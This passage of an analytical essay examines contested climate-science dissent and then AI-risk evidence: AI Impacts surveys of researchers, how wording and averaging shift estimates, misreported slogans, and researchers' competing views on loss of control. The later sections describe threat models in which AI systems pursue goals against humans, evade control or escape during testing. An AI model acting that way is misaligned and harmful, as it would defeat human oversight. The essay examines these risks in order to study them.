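The count of 85 critics against five authors does not measure consensus, because the organisers recruited the critics. Any list of signatures has the same weakness. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., in *Science is Not Team Sport*, praised the critics for their quick and substantive response but described the two reports together as a lesson in "how not to do scientific assessment".

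The National Academies, which advises the US government on science, provided a better check by reviewing the evidence on the EPA's original question. In *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025), it concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that later evidence had strengthened it.

Curry and McKitrick have both defended the report. On the day the rebuttal appeared, Curry complained that scientists and professional societies had offered "whining and posturing" and hardly any constructive criticism, apart from Carbon Brief's. She accused the American Meteorological Society of "consensus enforcement". McKitrick, in *How A Highly Politicized “Follow The Science” Crowd Is Using Litigation*, argues that the group had full editorial independence, drew heavily on IPCC reports and mainstream research, and had no contact with the EPA officials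 who were reconsidering the finding. He also considers the group's process more open than the IPCC's, because the IPCC chooses authors behind closed doors and keeps drafts confidential. But he says he has reviewed many IPCC reports by invitation, so the IPCC lets its critics comment before publication, while the five authors' critics could comment only afterwards.

### The courts and the repeal

Two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued the Energy Department on 12 August 2025 under a 1972 law that requires federal advisory committees to meet in public and open their records. The department argued that its climate working group had only exchanged facts and information with an official, which the law allows. Judge William Young rejected this defence in September, and on 30 January 2026 he entered judgment that the department had broken the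 law. The records showed that the working group had held at least 18 secret meetings.

McKitrick says that nobody asked the group for policy advice and that it gave none. Young found that it had, understandably, given the group's conclusion that aggressive climate policies could do more harm than good. But his ruling concerned procedure and did not address the report's accuracy. According to the Climate Litigation Database, he considered releasing the group's records a sufficient remedy, and he dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the advisory committee law. Volcovici, in *U.S. federal court says Energy Department climate group violated law*, quotes a department spokesman who accused the plaintiffs of trying "to silence scientists" and said that the report remained in the public record.

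The EPA completed its repeal on 12 February 2026 and abolished all federal greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks. Its main argument was that the Clean Air Act does not authorise vehicle standards meant to address global climate change, as Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* explains. Nilsen (2026), in *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate*, also found that the agency relied on legal arguments instead of challenging the science. The government had commissioned scientific dissent and published it alongside the proposal, but it based the final decision mainly on other grounds.

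Seventeen health and environmental groups sued over the repeal of the endangerment finding on 18 February, and a coalition of 24 states, with several cities and counties, followed in March. In mid-August the federal appeals court in Washington had still not set a timetable for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on the contrarian blog Watts Up With That? whose guest author accused the judges of stalling. On 14 September the EPA also repealed most of its 2024 carbon standards for power plants (Danish, Fleming and Schultz, 2026, *EPA Rollback Puts Power Plant GHG Rules In Flux*). On 5 October the appeals court refused to suspend the repeal of the endangerment finding while young plaintiffs challenge it (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*). That repeal remained in force in October 2026, although the court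 had yet to decide whether it was lawful.

### Tests for harmful dissent

Manufactured doubt is doubt that people spread to delay action, regardless of whether the evidence supports it. This definition depends on motive, which is hard to prove. Biddle and Leuschner illustrate the difficulty with the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that offered scientists $10,000 for results that contradicted the IPCC's fourth assessment.

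Scientists who work within an established theory expect particular answers and suspect their own methods before they suspect the theory, so wanting a particular answer does not by itself set the institute apart. Its financial motives may not set it apart either. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has argued that the desire for fame or wealth can help science by spreading researchers over many different approaches. Biddle and Leuschner accept that dissent motivated only by politics or profit would probably do harm. But they reject motive as a practical test because some contrarians are sincere, and because outsiders can rarely show that a scientist has no interest in the truth.

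Even the private emails of the Energy Department's Climate Working Group do not settle whether its dissent was manufactured. In one of the released emails (Climate Working Group, 2025), Koonin suggested publishing the draft that the department's internal reviewers had seen, but worried that this might reveal "too much of how the sausage was made". The House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Climate Working Group Sham* (2026) found many examples of ideological bias in the records. A more charitable reader could take Koonin's remark as an author's ordinary embarrassment about an early draft. Contrarians treated mainstream scientists' emails in a similar way after hackers stole them from a British university in 2009, publicising passages out of context as proof of misconduct.

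Biddle and Leuschner base their own test on inductive risk, which is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. People should demand more evidence when a mistake would be worse. For example, the philosopher Richard Rudner wrote that a manufacturer should be surer that a drug has no serious side effects than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Values therefore enter every such decision, so a test for bias can't rely on their presence alone.

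About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, found harmful effects, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies had used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A resembles. This choice made false alarms less likely but real harm much easier to miss. Toxicology experts had agreed that test animals should respond to the type of substance being tested, so the choice also broke a recognised standard.

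From such cases Biddle and Leuschner derive four conditions. Dissent from a hypothesis harms the growth of knowledge if:

- wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science;
- the dissenting research breaks established standards;
- the research avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public;
- these risks fall largely on different people.

Meeting all four conditions is sufficient for research to count as harmful dissent, but research that fails any one of them may still be harmful. The conditions don't require insincerity, so an honest researcher can meet all of them. Someone who violated the standards of physics research to attack Einstein's account of simultaneity would be doing bad science, but Biddle and Leuschner would not call it harmful dissent, because no industry or politician would use it to target physicists.

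The main test for telling bad dissent from good is whether the dissenters broke standards, and this test depends on the field having settled methods. It suits climate science better than the debate over AI risk, where the sceptics' opponents have few agreed methods for forecasting a catastrophe.

The other three conditions concern a topic's consequences more than the quality of the research. Another philosophical paper, *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, accordingly treats severe consequences and outside agendas as circumstances that help harmful dissent arise, and identifies skewed science and effective publicity as the factors that make the difference.

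### The test applied to McKitrick and Koonin

McKitrick is Biddle and Leuschner's main example. In 1998 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published a reconstruction of temperatures since 1400, which they later extended back to 1000. Its graph became known as the hockey stick because of its sharp modern rise. McKitrick and the Canadian researcher Stephen McIntyre claimed in 2003 that the reconstruction rested on bad data, but they had used an incorrect version of the data set.

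In 2005 McKitrick and McIntyre objected to the statistics behind the hockey stick. Mann's team had used principal component analysis, which reduces many records, such as tree rings, to a few main patterns. McKitrick and McIntyre argued that the hockey stick appeared only because the team had measured the tree-ring data against a twentieth-century baseline instead of a long-term average. According to Biddle and Leuschner, the pattern disappeared in McKitrick and McIntyre's own calculation because they had kept too few components and discarded the one that showed global warming.

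On this account, McKitrick and McIntyre meet all four conditions. They broke the basic rule that researchers should check whether what they discard is noise. Their error made warming look smaller, which favoured emitters, while the harm from underestimating climate change falls mainly on poorer countries and future generations. Politicians also used the work against the scientists it criticised. In 2005 Joe Barton, a Republican congressman, demanded funding records, computer code and other material from Mann, who had to find legal advice and lost research time.

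Two complications weaken the verdict. Biddle and Leuschner take much of their account from Mann's own book, though they also cite a separate 2007 study that confirmed the statistical fault. The hockey stick is also a different hypothesis from human-caused warming, so a scientist could doubt temperature estimates for the year 1100 and still accept that humans have caused the warming since 1950. The National Academy of Sciences later expressed high confidence in the reconstruction for the past 400 years and less for the period before 1600, which matched the uncertainty that Mann's team had acknowledged. Barton's use of the two papers damaged Mann more than the papers themselves did, which fits the view that publicity makes the difference.

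Koonin is a different kind of contrarian. According to the encyclopaedia article *Steven E. Koonin*, he was Under Secretary for Science in the Energy Department under President Obama and later wrote *Unsettled*, a book for which many people accused him of promoting climate denial. His best-known dissent is about how dangerous climate change is and how certain scientists can be about it, which are more uncertain than its cause.

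The Energy Department report, which Koonin wrote with McKitrick and the others, plainly meets the condition of severe consequences, since governments that wrongly dismissed the danger would leave many people exposed to it. It is less clear that the risks fall on different people, because consumers in rich countries would share the cost of cutting emissions, as Biddle and Leuschner acknowledge. The oil industry also had reservations about the EPA's decision to end the endangerment finding. Nilsen reports that its main trade groups had not campaigned for the decision, because they feared it would lead to a patchwork of state laws and a wave of lawsuits.

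The report's conclusions about the costs of climate policy do not by themselves meet the condition on producer risks, because any honest analysis has to weigh those costs. Whether the report meets the test depends on whether its authors broke scientific standards. Kopp's complaint that they misrepresented his research and the charges that they used data selectively are serious evidence that they did, and the National Academies' opposite conclusion adds to the doubt about their methods. The report therefore probably meets the test. But the test applies to pieces of research, so the verdict on one report that Koonin co-wrote does not extend to *Unsettled* or to his doubts in general.

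### The case against such tests

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object more broadly in *The Fight Against Doubt* that no available test can reliably separate harmful dissent from useful dissent, and that people who try to enforce one will silence honest critics. Someone who breaks a standard may be careless, or may be right that the standard is wrong. If the field's majority decides which it is, the test will tend to protect the majority. Critics can also apply the label to a person when the evidence concerns a single document, as Koonin's example shows.

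De Melo-Martín and Intemann also think the fight against dissent misplaces the blame for political inaction. People may oppose a climate policy because they distrust scientific institutions, or because they care more about the costs, and removing contrarian papers from the debate would change neither. The record since 2008 partly supports them. Think tanks now argue mostly about policy, and the EPA defended its repeal mainly with a reading of the Clean Air Act, so the repeal might well have happened without the Energy Department's report. But contrarian research did do damage in Mann's case, where it gave Barton grounds for his demands.

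The objection is stronger against measures that keep dissenters out of journals or public debate than against disclosure, which lets readers find out who commissioned research and how the authors worked. Judge Young required disclosure when he made the Climate Working Group release its records, but he did not withdraw its report. McKitrick considers even this suppression, because the lawsuit led to the suspension of the group's work while its report was still a draft.

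## What surveys of AI researchers show

Most figures on AI researchers' views about catastrophe come from one series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run four times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The project collected answers for the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026.

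AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach from leading AI venues. It drew on two machine-learning conferences until 2022 and has drawn on five conferences and a journal since 2023. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which answers criticisms of the method, that the project pays respondents $50 for about 15 minutes' work. Each respondent sees a random selection of the questions so that the survey can cover more subjects.

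The survey has two types of question about catastrophe. In one, respondents suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence. They then give a probability for each of five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median in the first round was 20% for the best outcome and 5% for the worst. In the other type, respondents give the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

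### The 2024 round

According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed invitations for its latest survey to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

The median probability that respondents gave for AI catastrophe was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts asked three versions of the question and received 1,489 answers in total. Of these, 49% were below 10%, 25% were at least 10% but below 25%, and 26% were 25% or higher.

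Respondents also said which worldwide pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. A faster pace and a slower one each drew 34%, and the current pace drew 29%. The share choosing a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%. But 72% wanted more or much more research on AI safety, so researchers who disagree about pace can still agree on this more modest measure.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
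|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | about 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Median probability of AI catastrophe, general question | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply | 2059 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so opinion may have changed less than the median suggests. Kauk calculates that the 2023 answers had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If the 2024 answers were equally scattered, and about half of the respondents again saw the general version, chance alone could produce a gap of about two points between the means.

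The median moved further because people tend to answer in round numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question. The median can be 5% when that share is just under half, but it rises to 10% when the share passes half. A few respondents in every hundred could therefore have produced the whole change.

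### How wording moves the answers

The general version of the catastrophe question covers extinction or disempowerment from any advance in AI, at any time. The second version covers only catastrophe caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third covers only the next 100 years. The general version includes both narrower ones, so a consistent group should give each of them the same probability as the general version or a lower one.

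In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer to the question about loss of control was 10%, twice the median for the general version. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the people who got the narrower question were probably not more worried to begin with. Respondents probably found a catastrophe easier to imagine once the question named a cause. The 100-year version had a median of 5% in 2023, the same as the version without a deadline.

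Wording has a much larger effect on forecasts of when machines will replace human work. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job. Yet Korzekwa and his co-authors report in the peer-reviewed paper that respondents to the 2023 round put a 50% chance on machines doing every task by 2047, but on their doing every job only by 2116. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 round. AI Impacts does not know why it is so large, though the different definitions may explain part of it. If researchers' forecasts of automation are this inconsistent, their forecasts of a catastrophe that could follow from it may also be unreliable.

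Probabilities close to zero are also hard to measure. Someone who considers AI catastrophe almost impossible might write 1% or 5% because the question seems to call for a whole number. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, one group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

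Grace replies that a person whose real estimate was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1% and would have no reason to write 5%. Many respondents also gave figures well above 5%, which are hard to explain as attempts to write a tiny number. She knows of no other study that has found such an extreme effect. Her argument supports the median but leaves the low end of the distribution in doubt, and she accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for probabilities far below 1%.

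The question covers disempowerment as well as extinction. Grace suspects that literal extinction accounts for a small part of the probability, because some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments. The result is therefore too high to quote as a probability of extinction.

Other studies define catastrophe far more broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study that questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of leading to catastrophe within five years if developers and governments carried on as usual. The study's examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single severe hurricane can cause losses that large, so an expert could give these events high probabilities and still think human extinction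 almost impossible.

### The complaint that the questions spread alarm

Some participants have sharply criticized the surveys. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he regretted answering the 2023 survey because it encouraged speculation about extinction without giving any mechanism. He also thought it was unclear what the imagined AI could do and when it would exist, and that such vague ideas distract from urgent present problems.

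Grace answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers believe existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. In the FAQ she adds that half the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction.

The 2016 version of the questionnaire included an excerpt in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that highly advanced AI could be dangerous, followed by three questions about it. Respondents who read the excerpt before estimating the risk may have given a higher figure.

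Van Erven is right that the questions are vague, which makes the answers hard to interpret, but more detail might not produce calmer answers. The median went up when AI Impacts named loss of control as the mechanism. A questionnaire that described several catastrophes step by step might alarm people more, because detailed stories often seem more likely than they are.

In AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to have good results than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad result at 5% or more.

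### Who replies

When *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the 2023 results, a reader objected to the 15% response rate. The reader argued that many AI researchers do not worry much about AI risk and that these researchers may have ignored the survey. Their answers, the reader said, would probably have differed from those the survey received.

Grace replies that 15% is normal for such a survey. In an analysis of 199 surveys, the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. This shows that AI Impacts did not recruit people unusually poorly, but those who replied may still think differently from those who did not, a bias that other large surveys could share.

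Grace's evidence about the respondents is more useful. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could have read at most the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Grace also calculates that if the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people, the true median would lie at the 47.5th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received. The answer there was 5%, the same as the median of the answers received.

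AI Impacts also asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% said the subject was a particular interest of theirs. Among those who had thought about it a little or very little, the median probability of catastrophe was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so AI safety enthusiasts do not account for the 2023 median.

This is good evidence that worried researchers were not heavily overrepresented in the survey. It is weaker evidence about researchers who declined because they had considered the risk and thought it absurd. In 2024 AI Impacts let people explain why they had declined, and only 12 did. Two of them said that one reason was to prevent the consequences they expected from this kind of research. A small informal poll suggested that such people could make up about 10% of non-respondents, although Grace doubts there are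 that many.

Even a group of that size could change the latest median. Suppose that in 2024 one in ten non-respondents refused on these grounds and would have put the risk below 10%, and that everyone else resembled the respondents. The share of researchers giving at least 10% would then fall from 51% to about 46%. The effect is small, as Grace says, but it would bring the median below 10%. If the bias were stronger, and researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, the true share would be about 34%, still a large minority.

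At least one other bias makes the survey's estimates of AI risk too low. In 2023, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and those who did reply gave higher probabilities of catastrophe. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, so their low response rate may have raised the estimates, but they made up only about one in ten of the researchers invited. Korzekwa and his co-authors conclude that most groups responded at similar rates.

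The survey also covers only people who publish. AI Impacts thinks the survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. These researchers may expect powerful systems sooner, but they could rate the danger either higher or lower.

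### Whether researchers can forecast a catastrophe

Some critics accept that the AI Impacts surveys report researchers' opinions accurately but doubt that those opinions are a good guide to the risk. They argue that designing image classifiers does not prepare someone to estimate the chance of human extinction, which also depends on politics, economics and how people would respond to a dangerous system.

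Grace largely agrees that the forecasts are unreliable and describes them as rough estimates, but she gives two reasons for collecting them. First, the surveys show that some people who work in AI worry about existential risk. Many had assumed that none did, which would be a strong reason for the public to relax. Second, she argues that every decision about whether to regulate a technology or speed it up involves a guess about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated one.

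The first reason is stronger because it requires the answers to be sincere but not accurate. The second depends on AI researchers forecasting well, and the survey's history gives little evidence that they do. The median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2042 in the 2024 round, and each round's date was earlier than the one before. Because the revisions all went in the same direction, the researchers were probably too slow to allow for progress they should have expected. This evidence is only about dates, though, and a researcher can be wrong about when a machine will arrive and still be right about whether it will be dangerous.

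### The survey in which 3% named existential risk

A University College London survey published in 2025 received replies from more than 4,000 AI researchers. Asked an open question about their concerns, only 3% named existential risk as the main one. Critics of Grace's work could take this as proof that AI researchers do not really fear catastrophe.

The two surveys measured different things. A researcher who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% may still worry more about misinformation, because misinformation is already here and the catastrophe may be decades away. Answers to an open question also depend on what comes to mind, whereas AI Impacts asked respondents directly for the probability of extinction. Someone who had never thought about extinction could sincerely answer 5% in the AI Impacts survey and never mention it in the other.

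AI Impacts found the same order of priorities when it asked about specific worries. In the 2024 round, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. The share was 77% for the manipulation of public opinion and 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

The low figure still raises doubts about how firmly people hold their probabilities. Someone who fully believed there was a one-in-ten chance of humanity losing its future would have reason to put that above almost any other concern. Some respondents may think that nobody can do much about the risk or that it is a problem for a later generation. Others may have given a number only because the questionnaire asked for one, and neither survey distinguishes between these groups.

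Grace considers the University College London survey the weaker of the two. Its response rate was 4%, and it apparently excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires. She says the team did not make clear how it chose whom to invite, and does not appear to have tried to reduce or measure non-response bias. These are fair criticisms, though she has a stake in the comparison. Such flaws could explain a difference of some percentage points, but a figure as low as 3% is more likely to reflect the question asked.

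### Polls from autumn 2026

AI Impacts' latest answers date from 2024, before the events that brought AI risk into the headlines in 2026. Newer polls are smaller and harder to trust. The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. All had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that had not been peer reviewed.

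In this poll, 30.4% of respondents found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8%, or about eight people, found it not at all plausible. Asked about AI's long-term effect on humanity, 48.5% expected it to be good and 9.7% expected it to be extremely negative. Almost 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half wanted development either slowed or stopped altogether.

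That is well above the 34% who preferred a slower pace in AI Impacts' 2024 round. Opinion may well have changed, but these numbers are poor evidence of it. With 103 respondents, chance alone can move a figure near 50% by about ten points in either direction, even if the researchers are a random sample. Cybernews also asked about the most advanced systems, while AI Impacts asked about the pace of AI in general. The word "plausible" is vague too, since a person could call either a 2% or a 60% risk plausible.

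Interviews with named researchers are even less representative than surveys. In 2026 Palisade Research, a campaign and research group, published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. The Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, published by SMARTmania, reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it found participants through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety team members are overrepresented.

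### Five estimates and three averages

Even with perfect sampling, the way a survey averages its respondents' probabilities can change the result as much as the choice of experts. If five researchers put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 90%, the median (the middle estimate) is 10%, but the mean (the sum divided by five) is about 25%.

The geometric mean of odds is a third average, popular among forecasters. It first converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). For the five researchers, the odds are about 0.0001, 0.0101, 0.111, 0.333 and 9. Multiplying these gives about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, whose fifth root is 0.051. Odds of 0.051 correspond to a probability of about 5%.

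All three figures are correct summaries of the same opinions. The table shows how they respond when one researcher has a change of mind.

| | Original panel | The 0.01% becomes 1% | The 90% becomes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 25.2% | 25.4% | 17.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.8% | 11.3% | 3.2% |

The mean depends heavily on the most worried researcher's estimate and barely changes if the least worried researcher says 1% instead of 0.01%. That same change more than doubles the geometric mean of odds, because it measures differences as ratios and 1% is a hundred times 0.01%. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are, so it is stable but may not reflect the view of a researcher who is almost certain of catastrophe.

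The mean gives the overall probability of catastrophe for a listener who has no idea which of the five to trust and picks one at random. The geometric mean responds sensibly to new evidence: if all five researchers learn something that should double their odds, the combined odds double too. But it fails if anyone answers 0%, because one zero makes the whole product zero. The real survey answers range from 0% to 100%, so an analyst would have to replace the extreme answers with less extreme ones, and the result would depend on the replacements. AI Impacts reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, and a minority of very high estimates causes the gap, as it does in the panel.

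The panel's results are also easy to quote selectively. Three of the five researchers put the risk at 10% or more and two put it at 1% or less, so people on either side of an argument could cite a true figure that supports them. Both figures leave out that one researcher thinks catastrophe is nearly certain and another thinks it is nearly impossible.

### How "half of AI researchers" became a slogan

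In their 2023 talk *The A.I. Dilemma*, the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin said that half of AI researchers saw a 10% or greater chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. The claim came from the 2022 round, in which the median answer to the loss-of-control question was 10%, so at least half of the people who answered gave 10% or more.

The slogan used the highest of that round's three median estimates for catastrophe; the other two were 5%. It also shortened "extinction or disempowerment" to "extinction" and presented the answers to one question as the view of AI researchers in general, although about five in six of those invited had not replied.

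In 2023, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that the claim rested on few people, because only a fraction of the survey's 738 respondents had answered that question. Grace replies to such objections that AI Impacts chose the fraction at random, so it should resemble the full group. Random selection does avoid biasing the result, but a smaller group makes it less precise, and a claim about "half" is fragile when many answers are exactly 10%. Random selection among respondents also doesn't address Mitchell's point about the people who never replied.

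Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the 2023 survey's median as though the researchers had agreed on it. The article also described the danger as AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. That scenario came from the survey's question about loss of control, which had a median of 10%, while the 5% median came from the general question.

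Across the three versions of the question in the 2024 round, 51% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance that AI would one day cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The old slogan was by then a nearly accurate description of the respondents, but they made up one in ten of the researchers surveyed.

The 10% in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) comes from one person rather than a survey. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that there was a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. The article's summary attributed the estimate to Anthropic's safety researchers in general and changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which moved the deadline several years earlier. Even before that change, Hubinger's claim was much stronger than the survey result,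 because it covered only extinction and only the next ten years.

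## How AI researchers divide, and why the division lasts

Surveys record how far apart AI researchers' estimates are but little of the reasoning behind them. Most of that reasoning concerns one four-step argument: developers will build AI systems far more capable than people, some of these systems will pursue goals that conflict with human survival or freedom, people will be unable to stop such a system once it acts against them, and companies and governments will fail to deal with the danger in time. Anyone who fully accepts all four steps should expect a catastrophe, and most sceptics reject a particular step.

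The usual illustration of the second step is a superintelligent machine told to make as many paper clips as possible. Without any malice, it could eventually turn all matter on Earth, including humans, into paper clips. Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal explainer, distinguishes this loss of control from misuse, in which a person uses AI to create something like a new virus. Researchers disagree most about loss of control.

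### Five positions

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, think losing control of AI is a serious danger in the near future. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about it. He points out that copies of a digital system can pool what each has learned almost instantly, which people cannot do, and that there are few examples of less intelligent beings controlling more intelligent ones. In 2024 he put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within thirty years at 10–20%. Bengio worries most about agents, systems that plan and act on their own, because nobody knows how to guarantee that their goals will match their makers' intentions. He wants developers to build AI that explains and predicts but does not act. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) records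 that he has given a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider catastrophe close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system behaves well, rather than writing its goals, so its drives may match the intended ones only during training. They compare this to evolution, which gave humans a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy, after which humans invented sweeteners with no calories. They also argue that engineers normally learn from failures, but the first failure with a superintelligent system would leave nobody to learn from it. Hinton and Bengio take the training problem seriously but do not consider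 catastrophe nearly certain. The two sides disagree largely about whether practice on weaker systems can teach researchers how to control stronger ones.

LeCun rejects the first step for current systems and the second step in general. Language models learn by predicting text, and he argues that this will not give them the understanding of the physical world that human-level intelligence requires. His new company, AMI Labs, is working on "world models" instead. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate (*Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*). This does not fully answer the paper-clip example, in which the machine takes resources because they are useful for its task. LeCun's position also depends on designers being able to limit what a system will do in pursuit of a goal, and his opponents doubt that they can.

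Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University compare AI with electricity in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They concede that its methods may improve quickly, but expect hospitals, courts and businesses to take decades to adopt them, which gives institutions time to respond. They expect people to control AI through audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs, as they control other hazardous machines. They also oppose restricting AI to a few companies, because that would concentrate power. Their argument is more convincing about AI's effects on the economy than about a system that escapes during testing, because such a system could cause harm without being adopted.

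Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender think that the extinction debate distracts from present harms. Their 2021 paper with two colleagues, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that language models stitch text together without understanding it, and that ever larger models bring problems such as energy use and biased output. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, they replied that it ignored what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and taking data. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, far more researchers expressed serious concern about deepfakes than about powerful AI with badly set goals, so there is little sign that the debate has distracted researchers themselves. It could still distract newspapers and legislators, which have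 limited time for the subject.

People who agree on the first step can still draw opposite conclusions from it. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect superintelligence within a few years but believe its operators will stay in control. They fear that a rival state will build it first and turn a short lead into permanent military superiority, so they want their own side to hurry. Some people hold parts of both views. Amodei has written that companies in democracies need better models than China's to prevail. He also said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Mint.

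### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and its rival OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post had more than 150 million views within days. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) lists several researchers who supported him.

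Their statements varied in strength. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with Coxon and gave the estimate described in the previous section, more than 10% within a decade. He added that the risk from present models is low and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. Marks also said that more senior employees are generally more concerned, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026).

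Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Such a loss of control need not mean extinction. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI was advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control it. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, was more tentative. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes him as asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and answering that he was not sure.

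KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* reported that Hubinger put the chance of extinction at under 10%, when he had written over 10%.

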